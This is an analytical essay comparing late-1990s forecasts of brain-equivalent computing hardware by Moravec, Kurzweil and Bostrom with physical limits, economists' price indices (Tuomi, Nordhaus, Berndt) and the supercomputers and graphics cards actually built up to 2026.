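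Moravec had placed particular hope in single-electron transistors and quantum dots. An ordinary transistor depends on the smooth flow of many electrons, and works less well when it is so small that the electrons behave like waves. The new devices use interference between those waves, so they work better as they shrink. At the size of 1998 circuits, a little heat disrupted them, and researchers had demonstrated them mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. Moravec expected them to work at room temperature once they were about 10 nanometres across, with over a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed.

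Moore doubted that anyone could connect a billion such devices into something useful. He also expected any replacement for silicon to struggle, because it would have to match, more or less in one step, what the industry had achieved with well over $100 billion of research into silicon chips. He remembered how hard it had been for silicon memory to displace magnetic memory, even though nobody had invested on that scale in the magnetic memory industry.

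He has proved right. The technologies that succeeded could all be added to existing silicon chips, whereas nanotubes and single-electron devices required manufacturers to start again. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, at a time when commercial silicon chips had billions. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves depended on a new technology taking over as silicon levelled off. Manufacturers instead kept developing silicon chips, including three-dimensional ones, which he had expected to be made from nanotubes.

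These cases partly support Moravec's claim about solutions waiting in laboratories. The solutions existed, but high-k insulators took over ten years to reach the factory, and EUV light took about sixteen from the prototype that Moore described. In 1999, Gargini thought the industry might need a replacement for conventional optics by 2008 or 2011. Manufacturers managed without one by putting water between the lens and the chip, which sharpens the image, and by printing a single layer in several passes.

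A promising laboratory result can also be false. In April 2002 Fixmer reported that Hendrik Schön and Zhenan Bao of Bell Labs had made transistors the size of molecules. Fixmer thought such devices might make chips a million times denser within 15 years, enough to support abilities close to human intelligence. That September a committee found that Schön had fabricated data. Bell Labs dismissed him, and the committee cleared his co-authors.

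### The energy needed to erase a bit

Engineering obstacles apply to particular ways of building a computer. Physics also sets limits that apply to all of them, and the most relevant to the forecasts is Landauer's minimum for the heat released by erasing one bit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

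The power a computer needs therefore depends on how many bits it erases per operation. An ordinary logic gate erases about one bit each time it works, and a single arithmetic operation can take from a few hundred gates to several thousand. For Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain, 10^17 ops, the minimum is:

| Bits erased per operation | Bits erased per second | Minimum power |
| --- | --- | --- |
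| 1 | 10^17 | 0.0003 watts |
| 1,000 | 10^20 | 0.3 watts |
| 70,000 | 7 × 10^21 | 20 watts |

Under Landauer's limit, a computer matching the upper estimate could thus erase 70,000 bits per operation and still run on the power of a human brain, so the limit does not prevent brain-equivalent hardware.

Computers of the time were far from this limit. Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing* compared it with a processor of around 2001 that had 30 million gates and ran at 1 GHz. A 100-watt computer at the limit could erase 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second, about a million times as many as the processor's gates could. If the processor also used 100 watts, each gate operation took about 3 × 10^-15 joules. At that energy per gate operation, a computer performing 10^17 ops per second, with 1,000 gate operations each, would need about 330 kilowatts.

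A factor of a million is 20 doublings. Frank extrapolated the roadmap's figures for transistor energy and found that ordinary computing would reach the limit around 2035. Moravec's and Bostrom's dates for brain-equivalent hardware are all earlier.

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion brains in 2049, or 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the machine would need at least 580 kilowatts at room temperature. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the machine itself within 18 hours. His forecast for 2049 therefore requires computers that avoid most erasures.

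### Computing without erasing

Such computers are possible in principle, because Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, loses none because the input can always be worked out from the output. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state.

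Computing without erasing information takes extra time and memory. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considered the increase slight, but he pointed out that some erasing is unavoidable. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right one, which loses information. A computer also can't undo what it learns from an outside world that keeps changing.

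Frank had helped build experimental reversible chips at MIT in the late 1990s, and he thought it an open question whether reversible computing could ever beat Landauer's limit in practice. The signals in such a machine have to stay precisely in step, and nobody had yet designed a timing device in enough detail to show that the whole system, timing included, would use less energy per operation than the limit. The best candidate he knew of was a design by Merkle and Drexler. Warren Smith conjectured that any such machine must have a fatal drawback, such as parts that it can use only once, but Frank did not find the arguments against reversible computing convincing.

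### A one-kilogram computer and a planet-sized one

Other writers asked how powerful a computer could be if its builders had complete control over matter. One limit concerns memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. An object with the mass and volume of a human brain could hold up to about 3 × 10^42 bits, while Moravec estimated the brain's memory at less than 10^15 bits. The bound is too loose to be useful to engineers. Frank notes that a computer with a radius of one metre that reached the bound would be a black hole with roughly the mass of Saturn.

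In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times per second. By E = mc², the computer's energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits.

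The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy to reach these figures, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors at the highest possible rate would require 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the sun. He also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing about one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 ops.

Sandberg's designs use less extreme materials but much more of them. The smallest, which he named Zeus, is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors form a layer only 1,350 metres deep at the surface, because the connections between them fill the rest of the sphere. It could store 10^47 bits and perform up to 10^49 ops, fewer than Lloyd's one-kilogram computer.

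Zeus shows how much such designs depend on reversible computing. Sandberg keeps it at four degrees above absolute zero, where erasing a bit takes little energy. At that temperature it can radiate only 10^10 watts into space, which limits it to 2.6 × 10^32 erasures per second, or about one for every 4 × 10^16 operations. If its processors erased a bit with every operation, Zeus would give off about 4 × 10^26 watts even at four degrees, as much as the sun.

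### Why room in physics gives no dates

Lloyd's computer is more than 10^33 times as powerful as Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, so the limits set by physics leave enormous room for improvement. But the forecasters hardly needed these calculations, because the brain itself shows that physics allows a brain's worth of computing in 1,500 cubic centimetres on about 20 watts.

The forecasts depend on the doubling time, and none of these limits determines it. Going from the 500 MIPS of 1998 to Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second requires about 140 doublings. That would take 210 years at 18 months per doubling, 280 years at two years, and 1,400 years at ten. Lloyd's result is equally compatible with all three. He called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and stressed that people might never reach the limits he had calculated.

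A physical limit can rule out a forecast, but it can't show that one will come true or, as Bostrom conceded, when anything will happen. Landauer's limit rules out Kurzweil's 2049 machine if the machine erases a bit with every calculation. Nanotube processors were physically possible in 2000, but manufacturers went on using silicon for the next two decades. Even Frank's date of 2035 for reaching the limit comes from the trend in transistors' energy use. If that trend slows, computers will reach the limit later or never.

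## Ilkka Tuomi against Kurzweil: whether the growth was exponential at all

Ilkka Tuomi disputed the claim that computing had grown exponentially, which both the forecasters and the engineers who warned that chips would reach a limit accepted. He had worked at the Nokia Research Center until 2001 and was a visiting scientist at a European Commission institute in Seville when he published *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* in 2002. In it he wrote that there was no end to the law in sight "simply because it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". He followed it with *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), and Kurzweil replied the same year. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two would also debate in person at Stanford that September.

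The forecasters took their doubling times from the past, so an error in those times would also make their predicted dates wrong. Tuomi calculated that over four decades, doubling every year produces about 100 million times as much growth as doubling every three years. People had applied Moore's law first to components, then to processing power and the price of computing, and he checked each version against the historical record.

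### Transistors

By Intel's own figures, its first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is an average of one doubling every 24.5 months, so these two chips support Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years and contradict the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months. At the two-year rate, the Pentium 4 would have had 52 million transistors, and at the 18-month rate almost 1.5 billion. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives almost the same transistor counts and puts the growth at 34 per cent a year, continuously compounded, or about 40 per cent from one year to the next.

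Tuomi objected that the growth between those dates was irregular. He fitted separate trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors up to the Pentium III. The counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

These trends make growth look slower than it was. Two of them are much slower than the overall average and the third is only slightly faster, so a good part of the growth must have come in jumps that the fitted lines leave out. Intel sold each design in many versions (the Pentium II had 18), and a new version often had the same number of transistors as the last, so fitting a line through all of them flattens the trend.

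Some of the jumps in transistor count were of little use for calculating, however. In 1998 Intel raised the Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months by moving fast memory onto the chip. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were also used for memory.

Tuomi also showed how much freedom people had in drawing the curve. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits went on sale in 1976, but judging by sales, they may not have been cheapest to make until about 1983. Moore's 1965 law was about the cheapest chips, so someone drawing a graph could place these chips at either date.

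### Instructions per second

The next version of the law concerns processing power. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rose about tenfold in the first ten years, or one doubling every three years. They then stayed flat for three and a half years after the 80286 of 1982. The best fit for the following decade has about the same slope as the one for the first ten years, though the few Pentiums in the data improved faster.

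Tuomi's own numbers suggest that more transistors and faster clocks could explain the 18-month figure. He concluded that they could not, because people were already using the figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But he reports that clock speeds rose about fourfold in the first decade. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in that time. Multiplying the two gives 128, which is seven doublings, or one every 17 months. House's arithmetic at Intel was therefore sound, but his reasoning failed because he assumed that every added transistor would do useful work, and the MIPS ratings show that many did not.

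MIPS ratings understate the progress, though, because, as Tuomi acknowledged, they don't measure how much data each instruction handles. Intel's first microprocessor worked on 4 bits at a time and the 80286 on 16.

Tuomi also argued that nobody could show that the power of whole computers had grown exponentially, because that power depends on the task and because software had absorbed much of the gain. Moore himself had complained that many things took longer on a 196 MHz Pentium running Windows 95 than on his old 60 MHz machine with Windows 3.1. This is a fair point about office work, but it matters less for AI, since researchers can choose not to use a faster processor to run more elaborate office software.

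### How a quality-adjusted price index works

The forecasts depended on the economic version of the law, that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Sticker prices can't test it, because the computers being sold also improved enormously. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, then fell by 1999 to about its 1978 level.

Economists deal with this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, which they call hedonic pricing. Suppose a 60 MHz computer costs $2,000 this year and an otherwise identical 100 MHz one costs $2,500. The extra 40 MHz cost $500, or $12.50 per megahertz. Next year shops sell a 140 MHz computer for $2,000. Nobody sold one the year before, but at that rate it would have cost $3,000. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by a third, although the typical buyer still pays $2,000.

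Real studies use hundreds of computers and several features. They fit an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory) + d

where b and c measure how strongly price depends on each feature, and d takes a different value each year. If d falls by 0.4 in a year (using natural logarithms), a computer with unchanged features costs about a third less.

The older alternative, a matched-model index, follows the price of the same computer from year to year. It misses the improvement when a new model is better value than the old one from its first day on sale. One study that Tuomi cites found that processor prices fell by 8.5 per cent a year between 1972 and 1984 when measured with matched models, and by 19.2 per cent a year with the hedonic method.

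Hedonic estimates have a weakness too, because the value of a feature keeps changing. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus describes a study in which the estimated value of processor speed changed more than tenfold from one year to another. The study's estimates of the fall in desktop prices between 1989 and 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 per cent a year, depending on the equation.

### Tuomi's slip

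Tuomi reported that by the early 1990s most studies had found quality-adjusted prices falling by 20 to 30 per cent a year. He calculated that prices falling at these rates would halve every 45 or 32 months, and he rejected the 18-month claim. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months.

Tuomi had treated a 20 per cent fall in price as a 20 per cent increase in what a dollar buys. When the price falls to 0.8 of its old level, a dollar buys 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much, an increase of 25 per cent. The error grows with the rate of decline. A price that falls by 50 per cent a year halves in 12 months, but Tuomi's method gives more than 20 months.

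Kurzweil noticed this. In his reply he pointed out that Tuomi had turned a yearly fall of 32 per cent into a doubling time of 30 months, when it should be about 22. The same mistake runs through the 2002 paper. Its later figures come from work by Ernst Berndt and his colleagues and from the economist Ariel Pakes:

| Computers | Yearly price fall | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
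| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktops, 1976 to 1989 (Berndt) | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989 to 1994 (Berndt) | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994 to 1999 (Berndt) | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995 to 2000 (Pakes) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction reverses one of Tuomi's conclusions. Prices were halving in less than 18 months in the late 1990s, according to Berndt's estimates. Tuomi was right that they fell much more slowly before 1989.

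The table also supports Tuomi's best argument, that economists did not know how to measure quality-adjusted prices. Berndt and Pakes studied nearly the same years but got halving times of 16 and 45 months, and his conclusion was hard to deny at the time.

Tuomi's claim that the growth was not exponential is weaker. Something that gets 20 or 30 per cent cheaper every year is getting cheaper exponentially. His evidence shows that the rate varied, sometimes greatly. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 12 per cent in 1988 and by 66 per cent in 1995. But a thirty-year forecast needs only the average rate, and such swings can cancel out. Such a forecast is difficult mainly because nobody knows the average rate for the next thirty years, and past data give several different averages.

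### Kurzweil's other numbers

Kurzweil also replied with his own measure, the number of transistors a dollar could buy, which had doubled 22 times in 34 years, or about every 18.5 months. This is a good answer to Tuomi's claim that none of the usual versions of the law had held, because one of the versions Tuomi lists has the cost per component halving roughly every 18 months.

Kurzweil then factored in the increase in transistor speed, which brought the doubling time down to about a year. The 12 extra doublings, from 22 to 34, amount to a factor of 4,096, about as much as clock speeds rose from 0.74 MHz in Intel's first microprocessor to 3 GHz in 2002.

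The calculation again assumes that every transistor does useful work on every clock tick, but transistors that store data in on-chip memory mostly do not, so it overstates the growth in performance. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 16 months between 1969 and 2005. That rate gives 25 doublings in 34 years, which means that only about three of the twelve doublings Kurzweil added for speed appeared in measured performance.

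### Nordhaus's series

Nordhaus estimated the cost of carrying out a standard set of calculations instead of using the hedonic method. This is much closer to what the AI forecasters wanted to know. His series covers 253 devices and starts with a clerk using pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. He used addition times for the oldest machines and speeds on test programs for recent ones.

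Linking so many different tests could have introduced a large error, so he checked the result. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By those timings, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as the clerk, while the linked series gave 4.1 × 10^11.

Nordhaus gives his rates in logarithmic form. Converted into doubling times, they can be compared with those from Kurzweil's formula:

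| Period | Nordhaus's series | Kurzweil's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | Almost no improvement | 37 months (from 1900) |
| 1945 to 1955 | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 39 months | 18 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 14 months | 14 months |

Since 1945 the doubling time has averaged a little over 18 months, close to the figure that Tuomi said the evidence did not support. The table doesn't show the steady acceleration Kurzweil described either. Progress slowed for four decades, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, then became very fast, and then slowed slightly. Overall it did accelerate somewhat, with the doubling time averaging 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and 13 months afterwards, but this supports only a rough version of Kurzweil's claim.

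The largest disagreement concerns the years before the Second World War. Tuomi's second paper questioned the early machines in Kurzweil's chart, and Nordhaus's estimates give good reason to question them. Nordhaus found that calculation became only about five times cheaper between a clerk working by hand and the typical machine of 1900 to 1939, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies that it became 6,000 times cheaper between 1900 and 1940. Moravec had credited mechanical calculators with a thousandfold improvement. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five events at a contest in Tokyo.

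Kurzweil's first machine, Babbage's unfinished Analytical Engine, probably explains part of the gap. It would have been expensive and slow, and it is a poor guide to what calculation cost in 1900. A chart that starts from it shows more progress than one that starts from a clerk. The quality of the data may also matter, because Kurzweil used some of Moravec's. Nordhaus, who took the idea for his study from Moravec, found some of Moravec's figures inaccurate and went back to the original sources. He warns that his own estimates for years before 1945 are also subject to large errors, but the largest disagreement he mentions between sources is a factor of three, which is too small to explain a gap this wide.

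This undermines Kurzweil's double exponential, because a nearly flat stretch followed by a steep one bends upwards on a logarithmic chart like his, just as accelerating growth does. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break between the two stretches in 1944, when electronic computers were about to replace mechanical calculators. If that change produced much of the bend, the bend is no reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

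For the 1990s, Nordhaus's prices fall much faster than hedonic prices, halving about every 14 months, against 22 months in a comparable study of personal computers. One reason is that the price of a computer also covers disks, a case and software, which were not getting cheaper as fast as processors. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 cost $218, while the Dell computer containing it cost $809. Someone assembling a machine to match the brain would mostly be buying processors and memory, so Nordhaus's rates are the better guide for the AI forecasts.

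### The dispute in years

Even so, the hedonic rates show what Tuomi's case was worth at its most damaging to the forecasts. The studies he cites of personal computers and microprocessors in the 1980s and early 1990s mostly found yearly price falls of between 28 and 35 per cent. Those correspond to doubling times of 25 and 19 months. Applied to the starting points that Moravec and Kurzweil used, they give these dates for a $1,000 machine equivalent to the brain:

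| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Prices fall 35% a year | Prices fall 28% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1 MIPS in 1990 | 26.6 | 2017 | 2033 | 2046 |
| Moravec, 500 MIPS in 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2026 | 2035 |
| Moravec, 100 MIPS in 1999 | 19.9 | 2019 | 2031 | 2041 |
| Kurzweil's 1998 computer | 27.0 | 2025 | 2041 | 2055 |
| Kurzweil's formula in 2000 | 22.9 | 2023 | 2037 | 2048 |

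Moravec's published dates already fit a doubling every 18 months, so a yearly price fall of 35 per cent would delay them by only two or three years, and a fall of 28 per cent by 11 to 16. These rates would delay Kurzweil's date of 2023 by 14 to 25 years, because he had assumed the fastest growth.

Tuomi's conversion error makes a difference of similar size. It would change the last row of the table to 2053 and 2064, both about 16 years too late. The error also seems to have spread to *The Pessimist*, where Kling uses a three-year doubling time taken from Tuomi's paper. Three years is about the middle of the paper's range for the early studies, 32 to 45 months. The middle of the corrected range is two and a half years, which would move the date of Kurzweil's machine from 2069 to 2057.

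### Customers from outside

Tuomi also argued that the usual explanation for why chips had improved so quickly left out demand. In that explanation, engineers shrink transistors and buyers follow. Moore's reasoning in 1965 considered only the cost of manufacture, as if the industry could sell everything it made.

In the late 1960s chip makers had trouble finding complex products that would sell in large numbers, until calculators and computer memory came along. In 1983 customers ordered about three times as many chips as they turned out to need, and by 1985 prices had collapsed. Intel shut about a dozen factories, dismissed a third of its staff and stopped making memory chips. The IBM personal computer revived the market, and the Web revived it again in the 1990s. Tuomi concluded that the industry's growth had depended on a series of inventions by other people, which nobody could predict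 by extending a line through the industry's past products.

His second paper applied the same scepticism to the industry's resources. Kurzweil's model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* depends on those resources growing exponentially. An industry that lays off a third of its workers does not fit a smooth curve, although a two-year slump may not matter over fifty years. The criticism weakens Kurzweil's explanation of the growth more than his dates, which he derived from a separate formula.

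In 2002 Tuomi expected the growth to end soon, because computing had become a noticeable part of national economies. He wrote of exponential growth in general, "It usually ends when it starts to matter." Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that growth had slowed but not stopped. Their rates, averaged over four tests and converted from base-ten logarithms, show that the computing a dollar buys in ordinary processors doubled about every 18 months from 2000 to 2005 and about every 40 months over the next decade. From 2015 to 2022 it grew so slowly that a doubling would take over 20 years, though that average includes one test on which computing became more expensive.

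Graphics chips did better, with their computing per dollar doubling about every 25 months from 2006 to 2015 and every 44 months from then until 2022. Manufacturers had developed them for video and games, and Coyle and Hampton date their growing use in machine learning from around 2010. Tuomi had predicted the end too early, but the continued progress again owed a good deal to customers the forecasters had not been thinking about.

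## The forecast dates compared with the machines that were built

After 2005 the computing power that a dollar buys grew more slowly than the forecasters had assumed, but much of the hardware still arrived about when they said it would. Supercomputers passed both of Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power within the years he gave, and a graphics card at the price Moravec forecast reached his figure in January 2025. The cheap machine that Kurzweil forecast is late and will probably not exist before the 2030s.

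Adjusted for US consumer price inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 in 2025, so a $2,000 machine in 2025 is roughly equivalent to the $1,000 machine that Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind.

| Forecast | Ops | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | June 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | June 2016 (peak) or June 2018 (measured) |
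| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2018 (16-bit) or January 2025 (32-bit) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $4,000 | 2019 | Not by 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 to 2023 | Not by 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | Not by 2026 |

### Timing a supercomputer

TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. It also lists each machine's theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic circuit were always busy. IBM's BlueGene/L passed Bostrom's lower estimate by both measures in June 2005, when its peak was 1.84 × 10^14 ops (TOP500, *June 2005*, 2005). That November, after IBM had doubled the machine's size again, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that it was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. That figure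 is the machine's new Linpack score, 2.8 × 10^14, divided by Moravec's estimate.

Supercomputers passed the upper estimate of 10^17 ops in 2016 by peak speed and in 2018 by measured speed. China's Sunway TaihuLight entered the list in TOP500 (2016) with a peak of 1.25 × 10^17 ops, but its measured speed was only 9.3 × 10^16. The first machine with a measured speed above 10^17 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which reached 1.22 × 10^17 in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Both dates fall in the first half of Bostrom's range. Supercomputers had passed Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 a few years earlier, by peak speed in TOP500's *June 2012* (2012) and by measured speed in TOP500's *June 2013* (2013).

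The result changes much more on HPCG, a harder benchmark in which the computer spends most of its time fetching data from memory. TOP500 publishes these scores too. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, reached 2.2 × 10^18 ops on Linpack, about 80 per cent of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 2.2 × 10^16, one per cent of its Linpack score. On HPCG, no listed supercomputer has reached Bostrom's upper estimate, and the fastest has only just passed Kurzweil's.

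Which test is fairer depends on the program. A computer simulating a single brain, connection by connection, has to fetch each connection's strength and then does only a few operations with it, which resembles HPCG. If it runs many copies of the same brain at once, it can fetch each strength once and use it for all of them, so Linpack is the better guide. Linpack also suits Moravec's figure, because an edge detector applies the same few numbers all over the image.

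### How many bits make an operation

The best machine to compare with the $1,000 forecasts is a graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090. It went on sale on 30 January 2025 for $1,999, about $1,000 in 1998 money.

The card's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip can fit more of them and do more operations at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549* lists 1.05 × 10^14 ops in 32-bit arithmetic and 8.4 × 10^14 in 16-bit. NVIDIA advertises 3.4 × 10^15 in 4-bit arithmetic (the Tom's Hardware table labels it 8-bit). The 16-bit and 4-bit figures assume that half the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, both figures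 are half as large.

| Arithmetic on the RTX 5090 | Ops | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | Just enough | 190 times too slow |
| 16-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 4 times as fast | 48 times too slow |
| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 8 times as fast | 24 times too slow |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17 times as fast | 12 times too slow |
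| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10^15 | 34 times as fast | 6 times too slow |

Graphics cards had reached Moravec's figure much earlier in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti, which cost $1,199 in 2018, could do slightly more than 10^14 operations per second, two years before the decade he had named. Kurzweil's forecast was too high in every row of the table. His formula gives 5 × 10^16 operations per second for the beginning of 2025, which is between 15 and nearly 500 times what the card in the table could do.

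The forecasters' own assumptions support using 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic for the comparison, since Bostrom allowed 5 bits per signal and Moravec one byte per synapse. But manufacturers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, whereas in a synapse count, the arrival of a signal is one. Correcting for that would double Kurzweil's shortfall. Moravec also counted general-purpose instructions (MIPS), which can do many things that a graphics card's arithmetic circuits can't.

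All of these card speeds are peak speeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially from the specifications. If a program kept the card busy only 40 per cent of the time, it would need a card two and a half times as fast to reach the listed speed. At recent rates of progress, that card would arrive two or three years later.

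### The rest of the computer

Moravec's $1,000 was for a whole personal computer, so the budget has to cover a processor, memory, a disk and a power supply as well as a graphics card. NVIDIA's next card down, the RTX 5080, cost $999 and left about $1,000 for the other parts. It could do about 2.3 × 10^14 ops in 16-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, which passed Moravec's threshold, and 5.6 × 10^13 in 32-bit, a little over half of what he required. Since one more doubling would be enough in 32-bit, a complete computer at his price is on course to meet his forecast of the 2020s by either measure.

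The purchase price doesn't include electricity either, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves it out. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, nearly thirty times as much as a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously costs about $500 a year, so four years of electricity costs about as much as the card.

### Moravec's memory rule

Moravec's rule of one byte for each operation per second implies that a machine performing 10^14 operations per second should have 100 terabytes of memory. The RTX 5090, which runs at about that speed, has 32 gigabytes, or about 1/3,000 of that amount. It could perform one operation on every byte in its memory in about a third of a millisecond, while a machine that followed Moravec's rule would take a second.

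Getting 100 terabytes of memory from RTX 5090s would take 3,125 cards and cost over $6 million. Ordinary working memory is cheaper, but in 2026 it still costs at least several dollars a gigabyte, so 100 terabytes would cost half a million dollars or more. To fit a $2,000 budget, it would have to cost two cents a gigabyte.

The rule was not as far off for supercomputers. Summit had 10 petabytes of memory, according to Yicai Global's *US Supercomputer Surpasses Sunway TaihuLight of China to Top 500 List*. That is one byte for every 19 ops at peak. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) implies that each of TaihuLight's 40,960 processors had 32 gigabytes, for a total of 1.3 petabytes, or one byte for nearly 100 ops.

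Moravec had explained the rule by what customers spend their next dollar on. Graphics and AI programs often do many calculations on each number they fetch, so their users gain from a faster chip even if its memory stays the same. That probably explains much of the change.

For supercomputers, Bostrom was right to treat speed as the harder requirement. Storing one byte for each of his 5 × 10^14 synapses takes half a petabyte, and TaihuLight and Summit both had more memory than that. More detailed simulations can need more. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, the neuroscientist behind the simplified neuron model, would have needed 10 petabytes to store the strengths of all the connections in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

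If a $2,000 machine has to store every synapse, memory is now a much harder requirement to meet than processing speed. Reading the data fast enough is also hard. To simulate a brain whose synapses each receive one signal per second, the machine would have to read all 100 terabytes of synapse data every second. The RTX 5090 can read 1.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so it would need 56 seconds to read the data once, even if it could hold it all.

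A machine that only has to match what people know may need far less memory. Thomas Landauer estimated that a lifetime's memories take up somewhat over 10^9 bits, and the card could hold about 200 times that. So the failure of Moravec's rule is serious for a simulated brain, but may not matter for an AI that stores its knowledge more compactly.

### Slower growth and one large jump

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years, give or take about three months. For the chips that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI thinks part of that gain came from researchers choosing better chips rather than from engineers improving them. For the best-value chips on sale each month, it doubled every 2.95 years.

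Bostrom had assumed 12 to 18 months, and Kurzweil about a year. The difference over those fifteen years is large:

| Doubling time | Growth in speed per dollar, 2006 to 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| 12 months | 33,000-fold |
| 18 months | 1,000-fold |
| 2.46 years, as measured | 70-fold |

Performance per dollar has grown somewhat faster since. Epoch AI finds that for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, it rose 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

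Epoch AI's measure for these years multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress. An AI developer who switched gained more than 49 per cent. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, likewise found that shorter number formats and circuits designed for AI had added to the underlying growth. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic makes the RTX 5090 16 times faster, but developers cannot keep making numbers shorter.

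If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.46 years, $2,000 will buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 ops between 2037 and 2043 in 32-bit arithmetic, or between 2031 and 2033 in 4-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros. His 2023 date would then be eight to twenty years too early.

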